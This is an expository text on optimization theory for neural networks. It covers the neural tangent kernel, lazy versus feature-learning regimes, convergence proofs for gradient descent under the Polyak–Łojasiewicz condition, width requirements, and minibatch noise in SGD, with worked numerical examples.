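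Geiger and colleagues looked for the boundary between lazy training and feature learning in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 images of clothing. Their networks already had a factor of 1/√m at the output, where m is the width, and they varied an additional factor α over 11 orders of magnitude. The transition occurred at α of about 1/√m, which made the total factor about 1/m. After rescaling, the test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against α√m. By α√m = 1,000, the networks performed the same as ones whose derivatives were frozen at their initial values.

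Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, object to explaining the behaviour of wide networks by how little the weights move. In the 1/√m scaling each weight moves by about 1/√m, but there are m of them, so the weight vector moves a distance of about 1 at any width. They argue that a wide network is nearly linear because its second derivative is of order 1/√m everywhere within a fixed distance of the starting point. An output scale, they argue, works differently, because a large α in effect shrinks the targets to y/α. Both mechanisms make κ small, so the criterion still holds. But "barely move" is true only of individual weights, or of the vector's movement compared with its initial length, which is about √m.

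Their counterexample shows that width isn't enough to keep a network nearly linear, even with the 1/√m scaling. Suppose a wide, nearly linear network passes its output through one more nonlinear function, such as tanh. As the final output moves from 0 to a target of 0.5, the slope of tanh falls from 1 to 0.75, so the derivative of that output with respect to the weights falls by a quarter, whatever the width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally destroys the near-linearity too.

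Laziness doesn't require many weights either, since the one-weight model is lazy at α = 100. The network also doesn't have to be able to fit its data. If the same model must give the same output for two examples with targets 1 and 3, it moves only to w = 1.00995 and stays there with a loss of ½. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that with too few weights, a model with a large α converges to a local minimum near its start, which may not be the best one. In all these cases, laziness depends on how strongly the output responds to the weights compared with how quickly that response changes as the weights move.

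### The tangent kernel

So far the comparison has been between paths in weight space. We can also follow the outputs directly. Under gradient flow on the average squared loss, the output on example i changes at the rate

df(w, xᵢ)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

where rⱼ is the residual on example j and

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

This K is the *tangent kernel*. Over the training set it is an n × n matrix whose entries measure how much correcting the output on one example changes the output on another. The entry for two images is large when the network's outputs on them depend on the weights in similar ways.

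The kernel depends on the weights, so it normally changes during training. Liu and colleagues point out that it stays constant exactly when the model is linear in its weights. In the one-weight model, the kernel K is 4α²w², which doubles during training at α = 1 but rises only 1% at α = 100.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved two results about fully connected networks with the 1/√m scaling in every layer. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, the kernel at initialisation approaches a deterministic limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. The kernel also stays at this limit throughout any fixed training time, for sufficiently smooth activation functions and losses such as the squared loss.

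A network with one hidden layer, one-dimensional inputs and fixed output weights of +1 or −1 shows why. Its kernel is an average over the hidden units:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ xx′ σ′(uᵢx) σ′(uᵢx′)

With many random units, the law of large numbers makes this average nearly the same for every random draw. During training each uᵢ moves by about 1/√m, so each term in the average, and the average itself, changes by about 1/√m. The output also sums m changes of about 1/√m, but it scales the sum by 1/√m instead of 1/m. It therefore changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to fit a target.

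In networks of finite width, the kernel drifts during training. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of depth 4 for 200 steps on a small regression problem. The kernel grew visibly at a width of 500 and stayed almost fixed at 10,000. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how much the weights and the kernel had changed after 131,072 full-batch steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. In their networks with three hidden layers, the relative change in the weights fell with width m as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the middle layers. The relative change in the kernel fell nearly as fast as 1/m.

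### Feature learning

A network's hidden layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, from which the last layer computes the output. *Feature learning* means that these representations change substantially during training. Geiger and colleagues equate it with a tangent kernel that evolves. Some authors, including Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call this regime "rich".

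In the limit of Jacot and colleagues, the representations stay frozen, in the sense that the inner products between the representations of any two inputs do not change during training (*Tensor Programs IVb*, 2023). Pretraining is therefore useless in this limit, since fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a randomly initialised one. The lower layers still help fit the data, because the vanishing changes in individual hidden units together have a significant effect on the output.

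Infinitely wide networks can still learn features if they are scaled suitably. According to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), networks with the standard scaling cannot learn features in the infinite-width limit without their outputs diverging. Dividing the output by another √m, with a learning rate that doesn't depend on width, solves this problem. For one hidden layer, this changes the scaling from 1/√m to 1/m. A further change to the first layer lets every layer learn features.

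Between the lazy and rich extremes, networks can change their representations by different amounts and in different ways. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that two labels are too few, and instead measures how training untangles the representations that a task has to tell apart. The definition does not specify how feature learning affects accuracy.

### Laziness does not require a small learning rate

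At α = 100 and with the loss divided by α², the one-weight model has a sharpness of about 4, so its learning rate can go up to about 0.495. With η = 0.4, the output goes from 0 to 1.61, then 0.62, then 1.23, crossing the target of 1 at each step as it converges, whereas gradient flow would approach the target from below and never cross it. The run is still lazy, because the weight stays within 0.008 of its start and the linear model, trained with the same steps, gives similar outputs of 1.6, 0.64 and 1.22. At α = 1 with a tiny learning rate, the run follows gradient flow closely to w = 1.414 but isn't lazy, because the linear model ends at a different weight.

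For wide networks, Lee and colleagues prove that full-batch gradient descent stays within a distance of order 1/√m of the linear model's path for any learning rate below a fixed threshold. Too large a learning rate can push the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds, but in practice the rate can still be far from tiny. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with α = 10⁷ and an initial learning rate of 1, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary versions. After training, the ReLU units of the lazy networks were active for the same inputs as before, a strong sign that the networks had stayed linear.

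These numbers depend on where the scale factors are placed. Dividing the loss by α² has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by α², so a learning rate of 1 with α = 10⁷ corresponds to 10⁻¹⁴ on the undivided loss. Jacot and colleagues note that their learning rate of 1 behaves like 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100. The meaningful comparison is between the learning rate and the stability limit, because rescaling the loss changes the limit and the equivalent learning rate by the same factor.

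## Why gradient descent reaches zero training loss in the lazy regime

In a lazy network, the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, so the residuals follow an equation simple enough to solve. The solution shows whether training can fit the data and how long it takes.

### An equation for the residuals

Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared residuals, L = ½ Σ rᵢ², instead of the average. This removes a factor of 1/n from every formula and only rescales the learning rate: η on the summed loss has the same effect as nη on the averaged one. Gradient flow then moves the weights with velocity

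dw/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(w, xⱼ)

The inner product of this velocity with ∇f(w, xᵢ) is the rate at which output i changes, which gives the earlier tangent kernel formula without its 1/n. The targets are fixed, so the residuals change at the same rates as the outputs. With r for the list of all n residuals and K for the kernel matrix, this means

dr/dt = −Kr

The equation holds for any differentiable network. If K is constant, the component of r along each eigenvector of K shrinks independently as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

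No eigenvalue of K can be negative, because vᵀKv is the squared length of Σ vᵢ∇f(w, xᵢ) for any vector v. An eigenvalue is zero when some linear combination of the example gradients, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. Small changes to the weights then leave the same combination of outputs unchanged to first order. If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, all the residuals in r decay to zero. This requires the n example gradients to be linearly independent, which is possible only with at least n weights.

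The one-weight network with targets 1 and 3 fails this test. Its output is w for both examples, so every entry of K is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. At w = 0, the residuals are −1 and −3. Gradient descent drives their average to zero but never changes the difference between them, so they end at 1 and −1.

### Two similar examples

Suppose instead that K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The gradients of the two examples are nearly parallel, so correcting one output also moves the other in the same direction. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for the part of the residuals that the examples share and 0.1 for the part in which they differ. Reducing a part with eigenvalue λ a hundredfold takes a time of ln(100)/λ, which is about 2.4 for the shared part and 46 for the difference.

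With initial outputs of zero and targets of 1 and 0, gradient flow gives:

| Training time | Output 1 (target 1) | Output 2 (target 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.034 |
| 46 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

The second output starts at its target, rises to about 0.4 because of the first example, and then slowly returns.

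Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies each part of the error by 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is the eigenvalue for that part. The largest eigenvalue is 1.9, so training is stable only if η is below 2/1.9, or about 1.05. This matches the earlier limit of 2 divided by the sharpness, because for a linear model the largest eigenvalue of K is the sharpness of the summed loss. At η = 1 the factors are −0.9 and 0.9, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 steps. Because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate and the part with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks slowly at that rate, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

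### Why the kernel stays well-behaved

In a network of finite width, K changes during training, but the length of r still shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) if the smallest eigenvalue of K never falls below some positive λ. The argument that this condition holds looks circular. K stays close to its starting value if the weights stay close to theirs, and the weights stay close if the residuals shrink quickly, which in turn depends on K.

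We can assume that the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ > 0 within some distance R of the starting weights, and then show that the weights never get that far. Under gradient flow the weights move at speed √(rᵀKr), while ‖r‖ falls at the rate rᵀKr/‖r‖, so ‖r‖ falls by at least √λ for every unit of distance the weights travel. Since ‖r‖ cannot fall below zero, the path is at most ‖r(0)‖/√λ long. If this is less than R, the weights never reach the edge of the region, and the assumption holds for the entire run.

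We can check the argument on a network with two weights, output ab and target 1. Its kernel is the single number a² + b², and a run that starts at (s, 0) has an initial residual of −1. Within a distance R of the start, the kernel is at least (s − R)², so the path is at most 1/(s − R) long. For s = 10 and R = 0.11, the path is at most 0.101 long. This is less than R, so the run stays in the region where the lower bound on the kernel holds. It ends about 0.1 from its start. For s ≤ 2, no choice of R makes the argument work, although the run from (1, 0) also converges.

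Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, carried out this plan for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and the 1/√m scaling. They fixed the output weights at +1 or −1 and trained the input weights. A unit with weight vector u is active on an input x if u·x is positive. For this network, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of units active on both inputs, so K changes only when units switch on or off.

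Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel in the limit of infinite width. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel. The rest of the proof, leaving out constants and the dependence on the probability of failure, goes like this:

1. With m of at least about n²/λ₀² units, the kernel at initialisation is close enough to its limit that its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ₀.
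2. If no unit's weight vector moves by more than R, a unit can switch on an input x only if |u·x| was below R at the start. For their Gaussian initial weights this has a probability of at most 0.8R. Summed over all n² entries, the change in K is at most of order n²R, so R of about λ₀/n² keeps the smallest eigenvalue above ½λ₀.
3. While it stays there, the residuals decay exponentially. Each unit moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖r‖, and ‖r(0)‖ is about √n, so no unit ever moves further than about n/(λ₀√m).
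4. This distance is below R if √m exceeds n³/λ₀², that is, if m exceeds n⁶/λ₀⁴.

If any unit left the region, there would be a first moment when a unit reached the edge. The kernel would be well-behaved until then, so by step 3 the unit could not have travelled that far. This conclusion holds for unlimited training time, whereas the result of Jacot and colleagues holds up to any fixed time.

Full-batch gradient descent with η of about λ₀/n² needs the same width, and each step multiplies the squared length of r by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. The proofs for SGD are similar. In a small experiment with 1,000 random points and random targets, Du and colleagues found that wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched, and the weights of any one unit moved less.

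### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The argument uses the kernel only to show that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. The general form of this property is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*,

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

for some positive constant μ. For the summed squared loss, ‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr, which is at least λ‖r‖² = 2λL if λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. So the condition holds with μ = λ. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is then at least 2μL, and so it decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt). If the sharpness stays below some bound β, gradient descent with η ≤ 1/β multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ at each step.

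A non-convex loss can satisfy the PL condition, which, like convexity, ensures that any point with zero gradient minimises the loss. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019) explain this algebraically in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*. Where the gradient of the loss is zero, Σ rᵢ∇f(w, xᵢ) = 0. If the example gradients are linearly independent, every rᵢ must then be zero.

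In the two-weight network, gradient descent can get stuck only at (0, 0), the only point where the kernel a² + b² is zero. A run from (1, 0) cannot reach that point, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² equal to 1, so a² + b² never drops below 1. The kernel rises from 1 to 2.24 during the run, so training is not lazy, but it still reaches zero loss. Laziness is one way to ensure that the PL condition holds along the path, because it keeps the path too short for K to get close to singular.

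Chizat and colleagues prove that any smooth model, whether or not it is a neural network, fits its targets exponentially fast if the gradients of its outputs on the training examples are linearly independent at the start, its initial output is near zero and its output scale α is large enough.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) prove a condition of this type directly for deep ReLU networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. If the network is wide enough, the squared gradient near the random starting weights is at least proportional to the loss, so there are no local minima or saddle points nearby. They also show that the error from ReLU's kinks, where the sharpness is undefined, becomes less important as the network gets wider.

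In practice, a network's weights often leave the region that their theorem covers. To see what happens there, Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the training path of a 19-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, at six stages of training. The gradient remained large enough, and following it still lowered the loss. This suggests that something like the PL condition can also hold along ordinary training paths, but the plots cover only two directions at each of six points, so they don't prove it.

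### How wide the network has to be

Many of the theorems differ mainly in the width they require. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) tightens the analysis of Allen-Zhu and colleagues with a better lower bound on the gradient and a better estimate of how far the weights move. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) covers networks with one hidden layer and measures network size in weights instead of units. In the table, H is the number of hidden layers, d is the number of input values, and φ is the smallest distance between two training inputs, with all inputs scaled to length 1. Each network has a single output, and the table omits constants and logarithms.

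| Result | Network | Required size |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ units |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | H hidden layers, ReLU | n²⁴H¹²/φ⁸ units per layer |
| Zou and Gu | H hidden layers, ReLU | n⁸H¹²/φ⁴ units per layer |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth activation | n² weights |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁴/d² weights |

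The exponents for Allen-Zhu and colleagues are those that Zou and Gu report. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state only that the width is polynomial in n, H and 1/φ. They concede that their polynomials are large, and attribute most of the size to worst-case bounds on the kinks of ReLU. The n⁶ of Du and colleagues understates how fast the required width grows with n, because λ₀ itself shrinks as examples are added. The guaranteed lower bound on λ₀ is only about φ/n², which makes the requirement n¹⁴/φ⁴.

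For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁸ is about 4 × 10³⁷, so the theorems for deep networks don't apply to any network that anyone could build. The n² weights of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi are 2.5 billion, or roughly 800,000 hidden units for images with 3,072 input values, which is large but conceivable. Their rule assumes inputs spread out like random points on a sphere, and the corresponding ReLU rule gives about 200 million units.

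In practice, gradient descent fits the data with far fewer weights than the n² rule requires, where n is the number of training examples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi found that it does so once the number of weights exceeds n by a constant factor. The network of Cohen and colleagues that reached 99% accuracy on 5,000 images had about 650,000 weights, while the n² rule would require 25 million. The comparison is rough because that network had two hidden layers and ten outputs, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

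Later work has reduced the requirements by changing the algorithm, the task or the conclusion. Eftekhari and colleagues need a number of weights that grows only linearly with n, but they use a weighted variant of gradient descent and still assume roughly one hidden unit per training example or more. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) considers classification with the logistic loss, a two-class version of cross-entropy. It requires a width of H¹⁶/γ⁸, where γ is the margin by which the linearised network can separate the two classes, and the width depends on n only through logarithms. It also drops the assumption that λ₀ is positive, which it criticises because λ₀ tends to zero as the training set grows. However, its bound on the training loss falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.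 The width is also still enormous when the classes are hard to separate, with a margin of 0.1 giving 10⁸ units even for one hidden layer.

*From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) derives the PL condition in a region around the starting weights of a network of finite width. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel K must be positive at the start, and the region must be small enough that the eigenvalue stays positive throughout. The paper's theorem then gives exponential convergence, assuming that gradient descent stays inside the region. Du and colleagues needed very wide networks to prove that it does.

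Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy networks may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, goes beyond the lazy regime and covers transformers with smooth activations. In this theory the constant μ varies from point to point and is positive everywhere except on a set of weights that a random start almost surely avoids. Gradient descent then approaches a neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient, and outside the exceptional set every such point is a global minimum. But μ can be tiny, so a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. This conclusion is much weaker than exponential decay to zero, but it holds under much more realistic conditions.

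### Three meanings of vanishing gradients

People use "vanishing gradients" for three different effects, and only one of them is a problem for fitting the data.

The gradient of the loss is Σ rᵢ∇f(w, xᵢ), where rᵢ is the residual on example i. It therefore goes to zero as the network fits its examples, even if the outputs remain as sensitive to the weights as before. Under the PL condition, a small gradient implies a small loss, so the gradient cannot vanish before the network fits the examples.

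Each weight also changes less as the network gets wider. With the 1/√m scaling, these small changes add up across the units, so neither the kernel nor the speed of fitting shrinks with width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about their theorem, in which the weight matrices move by a seemingly negligible amount. Each random starting weight is only about 1/√m in size, so a small coordinated change is enough to alter the outputs completely.

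Depth can harm training by shrinking the gradient. The gradient for an early layer contains the product of the derivatives of all later layers, which is close to zero when there are many layers and each derivative is below 1. If each layer halved the squared length of the signal passing through it, only about a millionth of the squared length would be left after 20 layers. The early layers would then contribute almost nothing to the tangent kernel K, and the network's output would barely respond to changes in its weights while its residuals were still large.

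The initial weights of a ReLU network are chosen to keep the signal at about the same length from layer to layer. ReLU sets about half of the units in a layer to zero, which halves the squared length of the signal, and initial weights with variance 2/m instead of 1/m compensate by doubling it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that with enough width the gradients neither vanish nor explode exponentially with depth, at or near initialisation. Width matters because it averages out the randomness of the layers. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a result of Hanin and Nica that the random variation of the kernel grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. The frozen-kernel picture therefore does not apply to a network that is deep relative to its width.

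During training, we can tell whether a small gradient is harmless by comparing its square with the loss. If both shrink together, the network is converging. If the gradient is tiny but the loss is not, the kernel has some very small eigenvalues, and the remaining residuals lie along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### Small eigenvalues and slow convergence

A positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees convergence, but convergence may be too slow to be useful. If the off-diagonal entries in the two-example kernel are 0.999 instead of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.001. Reducing the difference a hundredfold then takes a training time of about 4,600, which means at least about 4,600 steps because the learning rate still has to be below about 1. This would happen with two nearly identical images that have different labels.

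In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the number of steps grows as n²/λ₀², so a small λ₀ increases the training time as well as the required width. For random inputs, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need only about n/d steps, times a logarithm of the accuracy, which is modest for a dataset like CIFAR-10. But photographs resemble one another much more than random points do, so their smallest eigenvalues are probably far smaller. This poor conditioning may be one reason some linearised image networks end with low training accuracy. Chizat and colleagues note that in large or badly conditioned problems people usually stop training well before convergence, which makes guarantees for a finite training time more informative than guarantees about the limit.

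How much the small eigenvalues matter depends on the targets. In the example with K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], targets of 1 and 1 lie entirely along the fast direction, so training fits them quickly. Targets of 1 and −1 lie entirely along the slow direction, so at t = 1 the outputs are only 0.095 and −0.095, and the loss is still 82% of its initial value. If the signs of the outputs decide the class, though, the network already classifies both examples correctly, so training accuracy can be perfect long before the loss is close to zero.

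The convergence rate of plain gradient descent depends on the eigenvalues of the kernel, but changing the algorithm can remove this dependence. Zheng and colleagues analyse a method that rescales the gradient using the derivatives of the outputs, as in the classical Gauss–Newton method. They show that, for networks of fixed width, it converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the conditioning of the kernel, under assumptions that keep each update local.

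### The learning rate and the width

Most software puts the factor of 1/√m in the initial weights rather than in front of the output. Each output weight then multiplies a hidden activation of order 1, so the m output weights together contribute about m to the kernel, and the largest stable learning rate shrinks as 1/m. The theorems of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and of Zou and Gu both have learning rates proportional to 1/m.

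A wider network needs a smaller learning rate, but this does not by itself slow training. The small eigenvalues of K grow with the width m along with the large ones, so each step makes the same progress, and the number of steps in Zou and Gu's theorem does not depend on m.

Widening a network without lowering the learning rate can take training out of the local regime, where the theory applies. Aich and colleagues saw this with a classifier of handwritten digits. At a width of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weights drifted by 1.870 and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel fell substantially. Halving the learning rate cut the drift to 0.158 and brought the run back into the local regime. In Wang's theory for general architectures, by contrast, the scale of the learning rate depends on the depth and the narrowest layers, not on the largest width.

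## Why minibatch noise disappears as the training loss reaches zero

In lazy training, full-batch gradient descent fits the data because the residuals shrink exponentially. In SGD, shrinking residuals also remove the minibatch noise. Each example's gradient is proportional to its residual, so once the network fits every example, all the gradients are zero and the choice of batch no longer matters.

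### Residuals and noise

For squared loss, the loss on example i is ½rᵢ², where rᵢ is the residual. Its gradient is

gᵢ = rᵢφᵢ, with φᵢ = ∇f(w, xᵢ)

With squared loss, the gradient on example i is proportional to rᵢφᵢ, where rᵢ is the prediction error and the *feature vector* φᵢ lists how strongly the output on that example responds to each weight. When the network fits every training example exactly, every rᵢ is zero, so the gradient is zero for any batch and there is no noise.

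*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that minibatch noise is zero when the training loss is zero, for any loss that cannot be negative. If the average loss is zero, the loss on each example is zero. Each example's loss is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero.

The noise also shrinks on the way there. If SGD draws the B examples of a batch independently, the mean squared length of the noise is

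(1/B) [ (1/n) Σ rᵢ²‖φᵢ‖² − ‖∇L‖² ] ≤ 2βL/B

where L is the average loss and β is the largest ‖φᵢ‖². The typical length of the noise is therefore at most proportional to √L, and a loss 100 times smaller makes this limit ten times smaller.

As the training loss approaches zero, the minibatch noise and the full gradient shrink together, so the noise does not become small relative to the gradient. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and the training set has inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 2, so w = 1 fits both examples exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, the two examples have gradients δ and 4δ at w = 1 + δ. The full gradient is their mean, 2.5δ, and the noise with a batch size of 1 is +1.5δ or −1.5δ, which is 60% of the full gradient however close w gets to 1. Because both go to zero, the noise does not keep SGD moving around the solution.

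### SGD with a frozen kernel

In a lazy network the feature vectors keep their initial values, so the tangent kernel K is constant. With the averaged loss, an SGD step changes the list of residuals r by

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − (η/B) K Sₖ rₖ

where Sₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example in the batch and a 0 for every other example. On average Sₖ is B/n times the identity, which gives the full-batch step −(η/n)Krₖ. The rest is noise.

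The network's width appears only in K, which approaches a fixed limit as the network gets wider, so Sₖ is just as random in a wide network as in a narrow one. With the earlier kernel K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], initial outputs of zero, targets of 1 and 0, B = 1 and η = 0.1, a step on the first example moves the outputs to 0.1 and 0.09. A step on the second changes nothing, because its residual is already zero. A full-batch step moves the outputs to 0.05 and 0.045. This holds even in an infinitely wide network with this kernel. Wide networks in most software need a smaller η, but that doesn't reduce the noise, because K grows by the same factor.

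*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the gap between a network trained by SGD and full-batch descent on the infinite-width kernel. The bound has one term for the finite width and another for the stochastic updates. Widening the network removes only the finite-width term, so removing the stochastic term requires a lower learning rate or a lower loss.

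### Exponential convergence at a constant learning rate

Suppose that the model is linear in its weights and that some weights fit every example. Let w* be the solution closest to the starting weights, and let δ = w − w*. The residual on example i is then φᵢ·δ, and an SGD step on that example gives

δ′ = δ − η(φᵢ·δ)φᵢ

Taking the squared length of both sides,

‖δ′‖² = ‖δ‖² − η(2 − η‖φᵢ‖²)(φᵢ·δ)²

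If η is below 2/β, no step can increase the distance to w*, whichever example it uses. Averaged over the examples, (φᵢ·δ)² is at least (λ/n)‖δ‖², where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K. The average of ‖δ′‖² is therefore at most

(1 − η(2 − ηβ)λ/n) ‖δ‖²

The factor is below 1 and the same at every step, so the mean squared distance shrinks exponentially even with a constant learning rate. The same bound holds for larger batches, because a batch step ends at the average of the points that separate steps on each of its examples would reach.

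Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) prove a similar result in *The Power of Interpolation* for smooth convex losses in general, provided that the average loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They trace the linear case back to a method that Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of equations one equation at a time.

In the network with inputs 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 2, a step with η = 0.2 multiplies the weight's error by 0.8 if it uses the first example and by 0.2 if it uses the second. Each step therefore multiplies the squared error by (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34 on average. The general bound, with β = 4 and λ/n = 2.5, gives a factor of 0.4.

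Now change the targets to 1.1 and 1.9. No weight fits both, and the loss is smallest at w = 0.98, where the residuals are −0.12 and 0.06. The slopes there are −0.12 and 0.12. They cancel in the full gradient, but with B = 1 each step uses only one of them. The mean squared error v, now measured from 0.98, settles where

v = 0.34v + 0.2² × 0.12²

which gives v ≈ 0.00087. With η = 0.02 it settles at about 0.00006. For runs that start at w = 0, the mean squared error of the weight is:

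| Step | Targets 1 and 2, η = 0.2 | Targets 1.1 and 1.9, η = 0.2 | Targets 1.1 and 1.9, η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.00081 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00087 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 0.00087 | 0.00006 |

The smaller learning rate lowers the floor by a factor of about 15 but takes far longer to reach it.

Exponential convergence also limits the effect of the noise in a lazy network. Every SGD step adds a combination of fixed feature vectors to the weights, and the only zero-loss solution that differs from the starting weights by such a combination is w*. SGD and full-batch descent therefore both end at w*, and the noise affects only the path SGD takes there. In a network whose features change, SGD can end at a different zero-loss solution.

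### How large a batch is worth using

A larger batch averages out some of the noise, which permits a higher learning rate. In the analysis of Ma and colleagues, the learning rate with the best guarantee is

η = B / (β + (B − 1)λ₁)

where λ₁ is the sharpness of the loss, which equals the largest eigenvalue of K divided by n. With small batches this is about B/β, so doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. With very large batches it approaches 1/λ₁, and increasing the batch size further gains almost nothing. The change happens at a *critical batch size* of about β/λ₁. For example, if β/λ₁ = 100, the formula gives:

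| Batch size | Steps (full batch = 1) | Example gradients (B = 1 is 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 109 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,099 |

Batches of one example need the least computation overall, and batches of the critical size need about twice as much but only a fiftieth of the steps.

The critical batch size depends on how alike the examples are. It is n if all the feature vectors have the same length and are orthogonal, but only 1.05 for the kernel [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], because correcting one output also corrects most of the other. Ma and colleagues found that on real datasets it was typically several orders of magnitude smaller than n. They estimate that in realistic cases SGD therefore needs at least 1,000 times less computation than full-batch descent. These results are for convex problems that the model can fit exactly, and they concern only the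 speed of fitting.

### Convergence that doesn't depend on the smallest eigenvalue

The exponential rate is of little use when λ is tiny, as it probably is for photographs. Other theorems don't depend on λ. For any smooth convex losses, they bound how far the average loss exceeds its minimum after k steps, given the distance from the starting point to a solution. The most practical version applies to the *last iterate*, the weights that SGD actually ends with, whereas many older results apply only to an average of the weights over the whole run.

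Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, proved that with η = 1/β and interpolation, the loss of the last iterate falls at least as fast as 1/√k. The best earlier rate at this learning rate was k^(−1/4), proved only for linear regression. They also reached a rate close to 1/k, but with a smaller learning rate that depends on the planned number of steps. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, showed that any constant learning rate below 2/β gives 1/k up to a factor of log³k. No bound of this kind can fall faster than 1/k. For quadratic losses, which include the squared loss of a lazy network, they removed the log³k factor.

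Without interpolation, their bound has an additional term of about ησ*², where σ*² is the mean squared length of the per-example gradients at the minimum. Like the floor in the table above, this term goes to zero only if η does. In the bound of Attia and colleagues, the corresponding term grows as a power of k, and at η = 1/β it grows as √k.

These bounds describe how the loss scales, but their constants are large. The bound for general convex losses is 1,056 log³(ek)/k times β times the squared starting distance. It falls below the limit that smoothness alone puts on the initial loss only after about ten million steps.

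### SGD theorems for wide networks

In a real network the feature vectors change during training, so a convergence proof has to show that SGD stays near its starting weights. The sum of the step lengths bounds how far the weights can move. The average length of a step is at most η√(2βL). If the loss shrinks on average by a constant factor per step, this bound shrinks geometrically, so the average total length stays finite however long training continues. If the noise kept a fixed size, its accumulated effect would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, and the weights could eventually drift out of any region.

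The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues for deep ReLU networks also covers SGD. For squared loss, the number of steps needed to reach an error ε grows only as log(1/ε). For classification, SGD reaches 100% training accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018) proves that both SGD and full-batch descent reach global minima in two-class problems for a broad family of losses, and that the weights again stay close to their initial values. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) also covers both methods on two-class problems, but the width it requires grows only as a power of log n and log(1/ε). These results show that the noise does not stop SGD from fitting the data, though the first two require widths as impractical as those in the full-batch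 proofs.

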